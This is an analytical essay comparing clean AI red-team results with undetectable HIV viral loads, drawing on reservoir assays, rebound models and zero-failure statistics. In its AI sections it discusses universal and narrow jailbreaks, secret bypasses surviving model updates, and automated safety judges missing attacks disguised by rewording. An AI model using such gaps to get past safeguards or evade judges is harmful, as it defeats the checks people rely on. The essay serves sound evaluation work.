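# Can a clean red-team result hide dormant jailbreaks? A comparison with the latent HIV reservoir

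## The comparison and its terms

Antiretroviral therapy (ART), the standard combination of drugs against HIV, usually reduces the virus in a patient's blood until laboratory tests no longer detect it. If the patient stops taking the drugs, the virus usually returns within weeks from the latent reservoir, a small population of infected cells that the blood test does not measure.

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run a test that can end in a similar way. They train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, and add filters to catch what the training misses. A red team, which consists of people or programs working for the system's owner or an outside evaluator, then attacks the system to try to get the forbidden output. Sometimes the red team finds no attack that works. Timm,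 Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ran 1,500 combinations of known attack techniques against four leading models and found none that worked broadly on two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They added that this "does not guarantee security".

A red-team result is clean if the test found no failures of the kind it looked for. The question is whether a clean result resembles an undetectable level of HIV. If it does, it is good news about the present but leaves open what happens after the model is updated or people start using it differently. The same question applies to a period in which nobody reports a failure.

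### How HIV becomes latent

HIV mainly infects CD4+ T cells, white blood cells that help direct the immune response. Inside the cell, the virus copies its RNA into DNA and splices that DNA, now called a provirus, into one of the cell's chromosomes. In an active cell, the provirus soon produces new virus, and the cell bursts after about a day, according to Schiffer, Mudd and colleagues (2025) in *Applications and limitations of the passenger hypothesis for HIV reservoir persistence*.

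In a small share of newly infected cells, the process stops right after the splicing. *Quantification and localization of integrated HIV-1* describes the main route: an activated T cell becomes a resting memory cell, a long-lived cell that preserves the body's record of past infections, and the provirus goes silent as the cell comes to rest. Researchers still disagree about how much of the silence is due to the state of the cell and how much to random fluctuation in the virus's gene activity. Either way, the silence can end, and Wang, Simonetti and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring replication competent HIV-1*, define latency as "a reversible state of non-productive infection".

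Between 90% and 98% of the HIV DNA copies in a treated patient carry deletions or mutations that leave them unable to replicate. The reservoir consists of the cells with intact copies, which are the only ones that can restart the infection. Schiffer and colleagues estimate that it contains 1 to 100 million cells in most people on treatment, or at most about one in a thousand CD4+ T cells. Wang and colleagues give a half-life of 44 months, and at that rate a reservoir of a million cells would take about 73 years to shrink to one. It would actually take longer, because the decline levels off after roughly seven years of treatment. Reservoir cells copy the provirus each time they divide, which makes up for the cells that die.

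ART does little about the latent reservoir. The drugs stop virus from one cell establishing itself in the next by blocking steps in its life cycle that a silent provirus is not going through. *Biomedical Interventions for HIV Prevention and Control* notes that even intensified drug regimens have failed to clear the reservoir. Schiffer and colleagues cite an estimate that any single latent cell fully reactivates only about once in 14 years. But there are so many of these cells that rebound, the return of detectable virus after treatment stops, takes only weeks.

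### What a viral load test measures

Viral load is the number of copies of HIV RNA in a millilitre of blood plasma, the liquid part of blood without the cells. All the available tests count virus floating free in the plasma, as Peddireddy, Ojeda-Martinez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Virologic and Immunologic Monitoring in HIV Care*. They miss latently infected cells, which release no virus and are not in the plasma themselves. The tests therefore measure how much virus the body is releasing, and a patient with a large reservoir can get the same reading as a patient with a small one.

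The test can also miss virus at low concentrations. *Use and Interpretation of Quantitative HIV-1 RNA Test Results* (2025), from the US Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL), defines the limit of detection as the lowest concentration that a test detects with acceptable certainty, typically at least 95%. In one of APHL's examples, a sample contains 8 copies per millilitre and the test has a limit of 10. The laboratory will probably report "not detected", the same result it would report for a sample with no virus.

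The result is still useful. The US Panel on Antiretroviral Guidelines for Adults and Adolescents, in *Antiretroviral Therapy to Prevent Sexual Transmission of HIV (Treatment as Prevention)*, advises that people who keep their viral load below 200 copies per millilitre do not pass HIV on through sex. Three of the studies behind that advice followed couples through 144,631 episodes of condomless sex and found no infection that genetic comparison could trace to the partner on treatment. The same guideline warns that virus has reappeared as early as three to six days after people stopped their pills. Both can be true because the blood test measures the circulating virus, which determines sexual transmission, but not the reservoir that causes rebound.

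### Red teams and the safeguards they attack

The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, for groups that modelled how the Soviet Union would behave. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six AI red-teaming exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found little agreement on goals, methods or what to publish afterwards. Some teams consisted of hand-picked experts, others of crowd workers or visitors to a live event, and in some cases language models did the attacking. Crowdsourced testers who were short of time focused on the risks where attacks came easily, so even when a result is clean, it is possible that nobody tried the harder areas.

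A red team usually attacks a stack of safeguards. Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes classifiers as separate AI systems that accompany the model. They block requests or answers that look dangerous. Developers can also monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, or the numerical activity inside the model. Timm and colleagues compare the arrangement to an aircraft that can land with one engine out. A red team's result applies to the whole stack as it stood on the day of the test, so if a developer changes one layer, the new combination is untested.

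A jailbreak, or bypass, is an input or method that gets output the safeguards exist to block. Some bypasses have a much longer reach than others. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a wide range of harmful requests, and a narrow one works only for particular requests or in particular circumstances. Where the line falls depends on who draws it:

- Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as biology or cyberattacks. Their full test set has 72 requests per field.
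- Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ask red-teamers for one strategy that draws detailed answers to all of eight target requests. An answer counts if it earns at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards.

Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and considers every safeguard in use in the industry vulnerable to narrow ones. A developer can therefore truthfully report that testers found no universal jailbreak even when a fair number of narrow ones work. A red team that relies on an automated judge can also record successful attacks as failures. When Timm and colleagues compared their judge's labels for 600 attack attempts with human labels, they found that it had missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks.

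*Constitutional Classifiers++* takes a harmful answer from a model without safeguards and tests whether the defended system keeps a similar answer from getting out. In this respect, safeguards do to a model roughly what ART does to an infection, because they stop the output and leave its source in place. But a bypass needs more than the capability to produce the answer. It also needs a route from some input, past every layer, to that capability, and the capability's presence doesn't establish whether such routes remain after a clean result.

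### Three meanings of "dormant bypass"

A dormant bypass is one that no test or report has revealed, but that exists or could be brought back by some change. The term covers untried inputs, suppressed behaviour and unreported methods, and evidence for one of these is often not evidence for the others.

Untried inputs are jailbreaks that would work today if somebody sent them. Red-teaming can miss many of these. Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 of the more than 100 million valid combinations of their 67 attack techniques, and they left out every attack that adapts to the model's replies. "Dormant" describes untried inputs only loosely, because the model doesn't have to change for them to succeed. People only have to type something different, which may happen when a new group of users arrives, conversations get longer, or an odd way of formatting requests becomes popular. A model update may block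 an untried input, leave it working or make others work. It can expose an existing one only indirectly, for instance by letting users attach files they could not attach before.

Suppressed behaviour is the closest match to a silent provirus. Training may stop a model from doing something without removing its ability to do it, and there may be no practical input that brings the behaviour out in the current version. The obvious trigger is an update. Further training, even for an unrelated purpose, might weaken a refusal, or the developer might loosen a filter without changing the model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology. This illustrates how much an update can change without a new model, but it isn't evidence that any bypass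 came back. Without an update, users can bring out suppressed behaviour only if some input reaches it, in which case that input was also an untried one. Customers who train a model further on their own data are a mixed case, since they are in effect updating it.

Unreported methods are bypasses that someone knows about and keeps secret. They are dormant only in the public record, and their owners may be using them every day. Timm and colleagues expect attacks copied word for word from public sources to work less well, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. That gives anyone with a working method a reason to keep it secret. Such a method comes to light through a change in user behaviour, when its owner publishes it, sells it or reports it for a reward. An update does not reveal it and may well break it. But the research organisation FAR.AI found, in *Security Stress Test*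 (2026), that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unmodified on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A secret jailbreak could survive an update in the same way.

HIV has no equivalent of a jailbreak method that someone finds and keeps secret. This difference matters most for periods with no reported jailbreaks, which depend as much on people's willingness to report as on the state of the model.

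### Three claims to test

The comparison combines three claims. Each has some support in HIV medicine, but any of them could be false for AI models.

**A red team can miss jailbreaks that exist.** This is close to trivial, since no red team can try every input. The stronger claim worth testing is that models with clean results still have working bypasses often enough, and that these are serious enough, to change what a developer or regulator should do. Whether this is true depends on how many attempts the red team made, how it chose them, and the test's sensitivity, which is the probability that it finds a failure that exists.

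To show that something survived a change and can return, researchers have to show that it was present before the change. HIV researchers can do this with genetic sequences. Schiffer and colleagues report that proviral sequences typically stop evolving after the first six months of treatment, which suggests a reservoir of old virus rather than continuing infection. Software has no comparable record unless testers create one by running the same inputs before and after an update. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5. The ten universal jailbreaks that their expert-guided attacks had found in biology were gone, but the numbers in the four other fields were similar or higher. Testers can't tell from these totals which jailbreaks the update introduced and which were already there.

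A test can bound what remains, for example by showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten thousand requests of a given kind gets a harmful answer. For HIV, the population to sample is well defined, because a body holds a finite number of cells, and a laboratory can remove some and try to reactivate the virus. Nobody has a comparable list of the inputs to a language model, and attackers don't choose inputs at random. In the *AI Security Leaderboard* tests, 1,000 randomly assembled attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experienced red-teamer used the same set of techniques to assemble 500 attacks, which produced 385 against Grok and 231 against Gemini.

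## How HIV researchers estimate virus they cannot detect

No laboratory test can show that a patient has no latent reservoir. The most direct way to look for one is an analytical treatment interruption, in which the patient stops the drugs under supervision to see whether the virus returns. Wang and colleagues describe this as the only practical approach when the reservoir is too small for laboratory tests to detect. Rebound proves that the patient had a reservoir, but the absence of rebound is much weaker evidence that there was none, because the virus may still return later.

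### Patients whose virus came back

The best-known case is a child born in Mississippi in 2010. The mother learned during labour that she had HIV, and doctors started the baby on three drugs 30 hours after birth. *Absence of detectable HIV-1 viremia after treatment cessation in an infant* (Persaud, Gay and colleagues, 2013) reports that the baby's viral load fell from 19,812 copies per millilitre at 31 hours to less than 48 at 29 days.

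The interruption in treatment was unplanned. The family missed several appointments, and the mother later said she had stopped the drugs when the child was 18 months old. At 23 months the viral load was still undetectable. Researchers then cultured 22 million of the child's resting CD4+ T cells and grew no virus. But their most sensitive tests still found about one copy of HIV RNA per millilitre of plasma and a little HIV DNA close to the limit of detection. Persaud and colleagues thought that a reservoir able to restart the infection might never have formed, or that treatment had greatly reduced, "if not extinguished", it.

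*The transient HIV remission in the Mississippi baby* (Ananworanich and Robb, 2014) describes the child's 27 months without treatment or detectable virus as almost unheard of. Then a test at a routine visit in July 2014 found 16,750 copies of the virus per millilitre, and a second test three days later found 10,564. Genetic sequencing identified the virus as the mother's strain, according to *"Mississippi Baby" Now Has Detectable HIV, Researchers Find*, a statement from NICHD, the US child health institute that helped to fund the research.

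Two patients in Boston with HIV and cancer deliberately stopped their HIV treatment after chemotherapy and a transplant of blood-forming stem cells, which gradually replaced their immune cells with those of a donor. *Real-Time Predictions of Reservoir Size and Rebound Time* (Hill, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2016) summarises the tests done before they stopped. Fewer than one in 100,000 of the blood cells still came from the patient, and cultures of 150 million and 160 million CD4+ T cells produced no virus. Many people believed that both patients were in long-term remission, but the virus returned on day 84 in one and on day 225 in the other. *HIV Eradication* (De Crignis and Mahmoudi, 2014) reports that genetic analysis traced each rebound to one or a few latent proviruses.

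*HIV-1 persistence following extremely early initiation of antiretroviral therapy* (Henrich, Hatano and colleagues, 2017) describes PrEP Participant A, the most thoroughly tested person in this group. He was 54 and had joined a pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) programme, in which people without HIV take two antiretroviral drugs to avoid catching it. A blood sample from his first day turned out to contain 220 copies of HIV RNA per millilitre, although his antibody tests were still negative. The researchers estimated that he had caught the virus about 10 days earlier. A week after he started PrEP, his doctors moved him to a four-drug treatment, and his viral load soon became undetectable.

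Over the next two years, laboratories at several universities searched his blood, gut, lymph nodes, bone marrow and spinal fluid. They examined more than a billion CD4+ T cells and found no confirmed trace of HIV. One result was ambiguous. Researchers had injected 53 million of his cells into each of ten mice and stimulated the cells to reactivate any latent virus. One mouse developed a viral load of 201 copies per millilitre, but attempts to sequence that virus failed, so nobody could confirm that it came from him.

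He then stopped his drugs. The paper gives three figures for how long he had taken them: 32 weeks in the abstract, 32 months in the methods and 34 months in the results. Its list of tests during treatment runs to day 1,034, which fits 34 months and rules out 32 weeks. His viral load stayed undetectable for 7.4 months. On day 225 it was 36 copies per millilitre. Six days later it was 59,805 according to the abstract or 77,397 according to the results, more than 1,600 times higher on either figure. He restarted treatment that day.

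After the rebound, the researchers sequenced part of the viral genome. It was identical to the same part in the sample from his first day on PrEP, so his original infection had returned.

*In pursuit of an HIV cure*, a review of transplants and gene therapies, mentions a later patient, known as IciS-28, whose reservoir was undetectable 88 months after a transplant. The virus still returned three months after treatment stopped. These patients are all famous because they went so long without rebound, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. *A child with perinatal HIV infection and long-term sustained virological control* gives a better idea of the usual outcome. In one South African trial, 227 children stopped treatment, and only one remained in long-term remission.

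### What the assays count

Laboratories have several ways to look for the reservoir itself, and each counts something slightly different.

| Method | What it counts | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Viral outgrowth | Cells that release virus able to spread when a laboratory stimulates them | Too low, because one round of stimulation wakes only some of the latent proviruses |
| Total HIV DNA | Every provirus that contains the short stretch the test looks for | Far too high, because most of these proviruses are defective |
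| Intact DNA by two-region test | Proviruses in which two chosen regions are both present | Somewhat too high, because a provirus can have a defect elsewhere |
| Intact DNA by sequencing | Proviruses whose nearly complete sequence has no fatal defect | Too low, because copying such a long stretch of DNA often fails |

The viral outgrowth assay is the oldest of these methods and still the standard. A laboratory purifies resting CD4+ T cells from a blood sample, divides them among many small wells at different dilutions and stimulates them. It then adds uninfected cells so that virus from a single latent cell can multiply enough to be detected, which takes two to three weeks. The laboratory calculates the number of infectious units per million cells from the share of wells with virus at each dilution. Wang and colleagues give a usual range of 0.1 to 10 per million for patients on treatment.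 About 300 in every million resting cells carry some form of HIV DNA.

A well that produces no virus may still contain virus that could replicate. Researchers sequenced the proviruses in such wells and found that a fair number were intact. They synthesised copies of these, and the copies replicated. When they stimulated cells from these wells again, some released virus. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the outgrowth result as a minimum, and report that intact proviruses are more than 60 times as common as the standard assay indicates.

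The two methods for counting intact DNA also give different results. Fumagalli, Kaczynska and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced HIV-1 Control After Antibody Therapy is Associated with Autologous Antibodies*, applied both to participants in the RIO trial. In one group, the average was 9.32 intact proviruses per million CD4+ T cells with the two-region test and 0.27 with the sequencing method, a difference of about 35-fold. A statement that a reservoir is small or undetectable therefore means little without the name of the assay.

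### Why a sample can miss the reservoir

A perfect assay would still miss latent cells that are not in the sample. For Participant A, Henrich and colleagues estimated a reservoir of about 200 cells among the roughly 100 billion CD4+ T cells in the body, or one in 500 million. One of his outgrowth tests used 40 million cells. If latent cells are evenly mixed with the rest, a sample that size would contain none of them about 92% of the time. Even the 530 million cells that went into the mice would include only about one latent cell on average, and none about 35% of the time. All the laboratories together examined about a billion cells, or about 1% of the total.

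Henrich and colleagues calculated from the negative result in 40 million cells that the reservoir was, with 95% probability, below 0.075 infectious units per million cells. A body with 100 billion CD4+ T cells could therefore still contain up to about 7,500 latently infected cells.

The figure of 200 comes from two calculations. The first uses only the time to rebound and gives 0.0020 infectious units per million cells, with a 95% range of 0.00045 to 0.0063, or 45 to 630 cells. The second uses the mice. If the positive mouse was a true result, one positive in ten, with 53 million cells each, also gives about 0.0020 per million. If it was a false alarm, the experiment shows only that the frequency was probably below 0.0057. (The paper assigns these last two figures to the opposite cases, but the arithmetic fits only the order given here.) The agreement between the two calculations is encouraging,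 but the second estimate depends on one positive result that nobody could verify.

Taking more samples of the same kind would have improved the chance of detection only slowly. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of 200 latent cells, the laboratories would have needed to test about 1.5 billion cells, even with an assay that never misses. No such assay exists, and the reservoir may not be evenly spread. Most of the cells tested were CD4+ T cells, and Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that the rebound may have started in another type of cell.

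### Turning time without rebound into an estimate

Once a patient stops treatment, each day without rebound is further evidence that the reservoir is small, because a large one would probably have restarted the infection already. Hill and colleagues quantified this evidence with a Bayesian method, which starts with a probability for each possible reservoir size and revises those probabilities as results come in.

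Hill and colleagues give the example of a typical patient who has one infectious unit per million cells. A treatment then shrinks the reservoir by an unknown factor, and a laboratory cultures 100 million cells and finds no virus. If the treatment had done nothing, that sample would have contained about 100 latent cells, so reductions much smaller than 100-fold are very unlikely. Much larger reductions would fit the result equally well, but the sample provides no positive evidence for them, so the researchers give them less weight the larger they are. These probabilities form the prior, which describes what is known before the patient stops the drugs.

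The next ingredient is the chance that a reservoir of a given size would stay quiet for a given time. Hill and colleagues get this from a simulation in which each latent cell can divide, die or wake up, and a cell that wakes up either infects others or dies without doing so. Studies of ordinary patients supply the rates at which the reservoir shrinks, latent cells wake up and the virus grows. The chance that one awakened cell starts a lasting infection is less certain. Bayes' rule then combines the two ingredients:

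P(size | no rebound by day *t*) ∝ P(size) × P(no rebound by day *t* | size)

A simplified case shows how the time without rebound helps researchers estimate the reservoir's size. Suppose *N* latent cells remain and each has the same small chance *a* of restarting the infection on any day. The chance of no rebound by day *t* is then about e^(−*Nat*). If a reservoir has a 50% chance of causing no rebound for three months, one ten times larger has a chance of 0.5 to the tenth power, or about one in a thousand. Three months without rebound therefore nearly rule out the larger reservoir, but hardly distinguish the smaller one from an even smaller reservoir or none at all.

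The full model gives these estimates of how far the treatment had shrunk the reservoir:

| Observation | Estimated reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| No rebound after 3 months | 500-fold | 110 to 7,900 |
| Rebound at 3 months | 250-fold | 70 to 1,200 |
| No rebound after 2 years | 3,500-fold | 250 to 50,000 |
| Rebound at 2 years | 1,300-fold | 500 to 7,900 |

The ranges are very wide, and widest for the patients who have not rebounded. This is because a period without rebound is compatible with anything from a moderately small reservoir to a cure, whereas a rebound shows when some cell restarted the infection.

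The same calculation gives the probability that the patient will never rebound, which starts at around 1% and takes more than ten years to pass 90%. This is partly because most patients would need a reduction of more than 10,000-fold to be cured, and the prior assigns a low probability to reductions of that size. It is also because a very small reservoir can stay inactive for years before one of its cells happens to reactivate. The Mississippi baby's 27 months therefore fit the model quite well, although they surprised almost everyone at the time.

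These figures assume that latent cells behave in much the same way in every patient. When Hill and colleagues let the rates vary, time without rebound became less informative. In their example, the estimated reduction was about 145-fold before the interruption. Six months without rebound raised it to 1,000-fold if the rates were known exactly, but only to about 430-fold if they were uncertain, because a long delay might also mean that the patient's latent cells reactivate unusually slowly.

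Researchers can use time without rebound to estimate the size of the reservoir only if the patient is off treatment, because the drugs prevent rebound however large the reservoir is. They also need to know how often the latent virus reactivates, which they can estimate because many ordinary patients have stopped treatment and rebounded. To estimate dormant jailbreaks in the same way from months without a reported one, testers would need to know how often people find and report a working bypass of a given kind.

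### What the Boston patients' doctors could have known

Hill and colleagues applied the method to the Boston patients using only what was known at each stage. On the day the drugs stopped, the clean cultures implied that the latent reservoir had shrunk a little over 200-fold in both patients. The model gave each about a 2% chance of a cure and an even chance of rebound within roughly nine weeks.

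In June 2013, researchers announced that the two patients had gone 8 and 15 weeks without rebound. That news justified only a small change in the probabilities, to 3% for one patient and 6% for the other. Hill and colleagues conclude that the later rebounds were not particularly surprising. They did the analysis after the rebounds, so it was not a prediction, but the probabilities for June 2013 do not depend on how the cases ended.

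The times to rebound pointed to reservoir reductions of only about 220-fold and 560-fold. The optimism had seemed reasonable because the transplants had reduced the patients' own blood cells to less than one in 100,000. If the reservoir had shrunk in proportion, by at least 100,000-fold, the model would have predicted a cure in most cases. Hill and colleagues found that HIV could have infected some of the donor's cells while they were establishing themselves, which might account for the extra virus. Both patients had brief rises in viral load during that period, despite taking their drugs. This explanation is plausible but far from proven, because the estimates for the number of donor cells that became latently infected run from zero to 110,000 in one patient and from zero to 57,000 in the other.

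If this explanation is right, the doctors measured the disappearance of the old cells very accurately, while the treatment let a new reservoir form in cells that were not considered dangerous in this test. Developers could make a similar mistake by confirming that an update removed every known bypass without checking whether it introduced others.

The cell counts in these papers are hard to compare directly because the papers assume different total numbers of CD4+ T cells in the body. Hill and colleagues put the second Boston patient's reservoir at 1,800 cells, nine times the figure for Participant A, although the virus returned on day 225 in both. Hill and colleagues assume a trillion CD4+ T cells and Henrich and colleagues assume 100 billion, which accounts for nearly all of the gap. As a share of all CD4+ T cells, the two reservoirs are almost the same size.

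### How often to test

The same model can be used to schedule the regular blood tests that a patient needs after stopping treatment. Hill and colleagues choose the intervals so that the chance of rebound between consecutive tests is always 5%. Tests are infrequent at first, because rebound in the first two weeks is rare even in patients with a full-sized reservoir. The frequency peaks at four tests a week about three weeks after the drugs stop, then falls below one a week after around 100 days and below one a month after about a year and a half. If researchers accept a 10% chance of rebound between tests, two a week are enough at the peak.

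This schedule keeps the risk per interval constant, but it does not catch every rebound early. Viral load can climb from below 50 copies per millilitre to 10,000 in about two weeks, or in as little as five days in someone whose immune system has no defences against HIV. During that time the virus infects new cells, some of which become latent, so a late discovery could undo whatever the treatment had achieved. Hill and colleagues estimate that the reservoir will return almost to its original size before anyone notices the rebound, unless patients are tested at least every two weeks with the most sensitive assays.

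To catch a rebound quickly, researchers have to keep testing often for as long as the interruption lasts, even when the chance of rebound in any one week has become very small. Weekly tests can still give little warning, as with Participant A, whose viral load went from barely detectable to tens of thousands between two of them.

### When the same reasoning supports a cure

Like the Boston patients, the London patient had HIV and lymphoma and received a stem-cell transplant. Unlike the Boston donors, the London donor had inherited a mutation from both parents that leaves cells without CCR5, the surface protein that most strains of HIV attach to when entering cells. The transplant therefore removed most of the old reservoir and also replaced most of the cells that the virus could have infected next.

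Gupta, Peppa and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence for HIV-1 cure after CCR5Δ32/Δ32 allogeneic haemopoietic stem-cell transplantation*, used an extended version of the model from the Boston analysis. They gave it two observations: 29 months without rebound, and a culture of 24 million CD4+ T cells that grew no virus. The probability of lifelong remission then depended on what share of the cells that HIV can target came from the donor:

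- 38% if the donor's cells gave no protection
- 87% if half of the target cells were protected
- 98% if 80% of them were protected
- more than 99% if 90% of them were protected

About 99% of the T cells in the patient's blood came from the donor. Gupta and colleagues considered lower percentages because the donor share might be smaller in tissues where HIV replicates. As with herd immunity, once enough cells are resistant, each infected cell infects fewer than one other on average, so a latent cell that reactivates can't start a growing infection.

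The London patient had been off treatment for about as long as the Mississippi baby had been when the baby's virus returned. Based on that time alone, a cure would have been less likely than not. The case was convincing because there was independent evidence of a mechanism that would stop the virus from spreading even if some latent cells had survived.

Oddly, the laboratory results were less clean than Participant A's. A lymph node contained 33 copies of one HIV DNA segment and 26 of another per million cells, but tests for a third segment and for intact proviruses were negative. Gupta and colleagues interpret these traces as "fossils", remnants that probably cannot produce virus. In control samples without HIV, about one reaction in 40 had given a single false signal, so they decided before interpreting the results to count single signals as negative. They could not sequence the traces,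 so they do not completely rule out surviving intact virus.

The mutation does not protect against some HIV strains, which enter cells through a different protein, CXCR4. *In pursuit of an HIV cure* describes a patient in Essen whose virus rebounded quickly after the same kind of transplant. The rebound came from a CXCR4 strain that had made up a tiny minority of the patient's virus before the operation. The case fairly closely resembles a safeguard that blocks the common attacks but leaves a rare one working. A test that samples attacks in proportion to how common they are would probably miss the one that still works after the safeguard is added.

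A long remission can also follow a transplant without protected cells. *Absence of viral rebound for 18 months without antiretrovirals* (Sáez-Cirión, Mamez and colleagues, 2023) reports a patient whose donor had ordinary CCR5, like the donors in Boston. That patient had already gone more than twice as long without rebound as either Boston patient. Still, the London model gave a patient without protection only a 38% chance of lasting remission after 29 months without rebound, so 18 months would leave considerable doubt.

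### Reservoir size is a weak predictor

The model treats the number of latent cells as the main factor in when the virus returns. Data from two recent groups of patients suggest that, at least within the range doctors usually see, this number is not much use for predicting an individual's outcome.

Pannus, Rutsaert and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid viral rebound after analytical treatment interruption*, looked for patients with unusually small and inactive reservoirs. They screened 114 volunteers at four Belgian HIV centres and kept those with fewer than 66 copies of HIV DNA and fewer than 10 copies of one form of HIV RNA per million of the white blood cells tested. Sixteen of them stopped treatment, and the virus returned in all sixteen within two to eight weeks. None of the other measurements they tried, including viral outgrowth, traces of virus in plasma and time on treatment, predicted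 who would rebound sooner.

This result supports the model more than it contradicts it. The median outgrowth result in these patients was 0.042 infectious units per million cells, about 24 times lower than the typical value that Hill and colleagues use. They calculate that delaying rebound by even a few months requires shrinking the reservoir 100-fold to 1,000-fold. The Belgian patients' reservoirs were very small compared with other patients' but still large enough to restart the infection almost at once. With only sixteen people and such similar reservoirs, the study also had little chance of finding a predictor.

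The RIO trial is harder to reconcile with the model. It recruited 68 people who had started treatment soon after infection. Half received infusions of two long-acting antibodies against HIV and half received salt water, and all of them stopped their usual drugs two days after the first infusion. Fumagalli and colleagues report that people in the control group restarted treatment after 8.4 weeks on average, and people in the antibody group after 47.4 weeks. The two groups' reservoirs had been about the same size at the start. Within each group, the number of intact proviruses, measured with either of two assays, did not correlate significantly with the time to restarting treatment.

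How well antibodies worked against the virus in a person's own reservoir was a better guide. Six people in the antibody group already had their own antibodies that could neutralise it, and they stayed off treatment for an average of 108 weeks. The 13 without such antibodies stayed off treatment for 27.5 weeks. In the control group, which received no infusions, having these antibodies made no measurable difference.

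The researchers also compared the virus that returned with the virus they had found beforehand. Among nine people in the control group, they had identified 33 distinct families of intact provirus in the blood. Only two matched the virus that restarted the infection. Fumagalli and colleagues consider several explanations. One is that the patient's antibodies hold back the common families, but most of the people with no match had no measurable antibodies of this kind.

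Three things limit what we can conclude from the missing correlation. Everyone in the trial had started treatment early, so their reservoirs were all fairly small. Of the 29 people the researchers followed in the antibody group, 13 chose to restart treatment before their viral load required it. And the model predicts large differences between patients with identical reservoirs, because rebound depends on when a single cell happens to reactivate. Hill and colleagues calculated that a trial would need between 40 and 150 patients to estimate reliably how much a treatment had shrunk the reservoir.

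But chance and small numbers do not explain why so few of the proviruses in the blood matched the rebound virus. Similarly, the failures a red team can find and count may not be the ones that later cause trouble. The number of known bypasses would then be a poor measure of risk, even if the red team had counted them perfectly.

### What an undetectable viral load does predict

The ordinary viral load test remains a good guide to sexual transmission, and the evidence for that is also a count of zero, in this case zero transmissions between partners. The two PARTNER studies followed couples who had sex without condoms while one partner had HIV and a viral load below 200 copies per millilitre on treatment. The first, published in 2016, covered 1,238 couple-years, and the second, published in 2019, covered 1,593 couple-years among gay men.

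Neither study found any transmission within a couple. Some of the HIV-negative partners became infected, including 15 men in the second study, but genetic comparison showed that the virus had come from someone else. Without that comparison, the researchers could not have distinguished these infections from treatment failures.

The researchers reported how high the true transmission rate could be, because observing zero transmissions does not establish a rate of zero. The upper 95% confidence limit was 0.30 transmissions per 100 couple-years in the first study and 0.23 in the second, or about one transmission per 435 couple-years. The second limit is lower only because that study included more couple-years of follow-up, since the upper limit after zero events depends on the amount of observation.

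The PARTNER studies could support such a strong conclusion because they counted the outcome people cared about, in couples living their normal lives, while treatment kept the virus suppressed.

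## What zero failures in a test can prove

The upper limits in the PARTNER studies and the limit on Participant A's reservoir come from the same short calculation for tests that find nothing. It also applies to requests to a language model if the requests meet certain conditions.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each request in a test has the same probability *p* of getting a harmful answer, and that the requests are independent of one another. One request passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

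(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. For Participant A, 3 divided by 40 million cells is 0.075 per million, the limit Henrich and colleagues reported. The PARTNER limits fit the same formula if 3 is replaced with 3.7, the value for a two-sided 95% interval.

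If a red team sends a model 3,000 independent requests and gets no harmful answers, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, ten million requests of the same kind would produce an average of 10,000 harmful answers. The true number could be zero, but a model that fails at that rate has a one in twenty chance of passing the test. The red team would need 30 million requests without a harmful answer to lower the limit to one in ten million.

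### When the judge misses failures

A test of this size usually relies on an automated judge, a language model that labels each answer as harmful or harmless. If the judge catches only a fraction *s* of the harmful answers, failures appear in the record at a rate of *ps* instead of *p*. A clean record then shows that *ps* is below 3/*n*, so the limit on the true rate is

*p* ≤ 3/(*ns*)

The judge that Timm and colleagues used missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks, so *s* was 0.764. With that judge, 3,000 clean requests put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.13%, or about 13,000 failures in ten million requests.

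Other judges miss a smaller share of unsafe responses. In *SARSteer* (2025), the judge missed three of the 186 responses that human annotators called unsafe, so *s* was about 0.98. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a judge missed 26 violations in a sample of 270 responses. The sample contained about 195 violations, inferred from the paper's other figures, so *s* was about 0.87. Both papers divide the misses by all responses, including harmless ones, which gives error rates of 0.6% and 9.6%. As a share of unsafe responses, which is the rate needed here, the misses are 1.6% and 13%.

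With values like these the correction is minor, but *s* can change with the type of attack. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven automated judges on four models' answers to Chinese requests, most of which had been reworded by one of 21 methods to hide the intent. Two of these methods lowered the catch rate of all seven judges. A tester who measures *s* on plainly worded failures will therefore overestimate it for failures disguised in these ways. If *s* drops to 0.1 for some kind of attack, 3,000 clean requests of that kind can only show that the failure rate is at most 1%. If the judge never detects the failure, no number of clean requests can put a limit on its rate.

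*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four judges were on average only slightly better than chance at reproducing human labels for answers that models had given under attack, but its sample makes this hard to apply to clean results. People labelled 6,642 answers, all of which another judge had already flagged as harmful, and considered 5,205 of them harmless. Such false alarms exaggerate how well an attack works but can't produce a false clean result. That happens when a judge passes harmful answers, and nobody read the answers that the first judge had passed. The study does give a reason to doubt that a second judge would fix the problem, because the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

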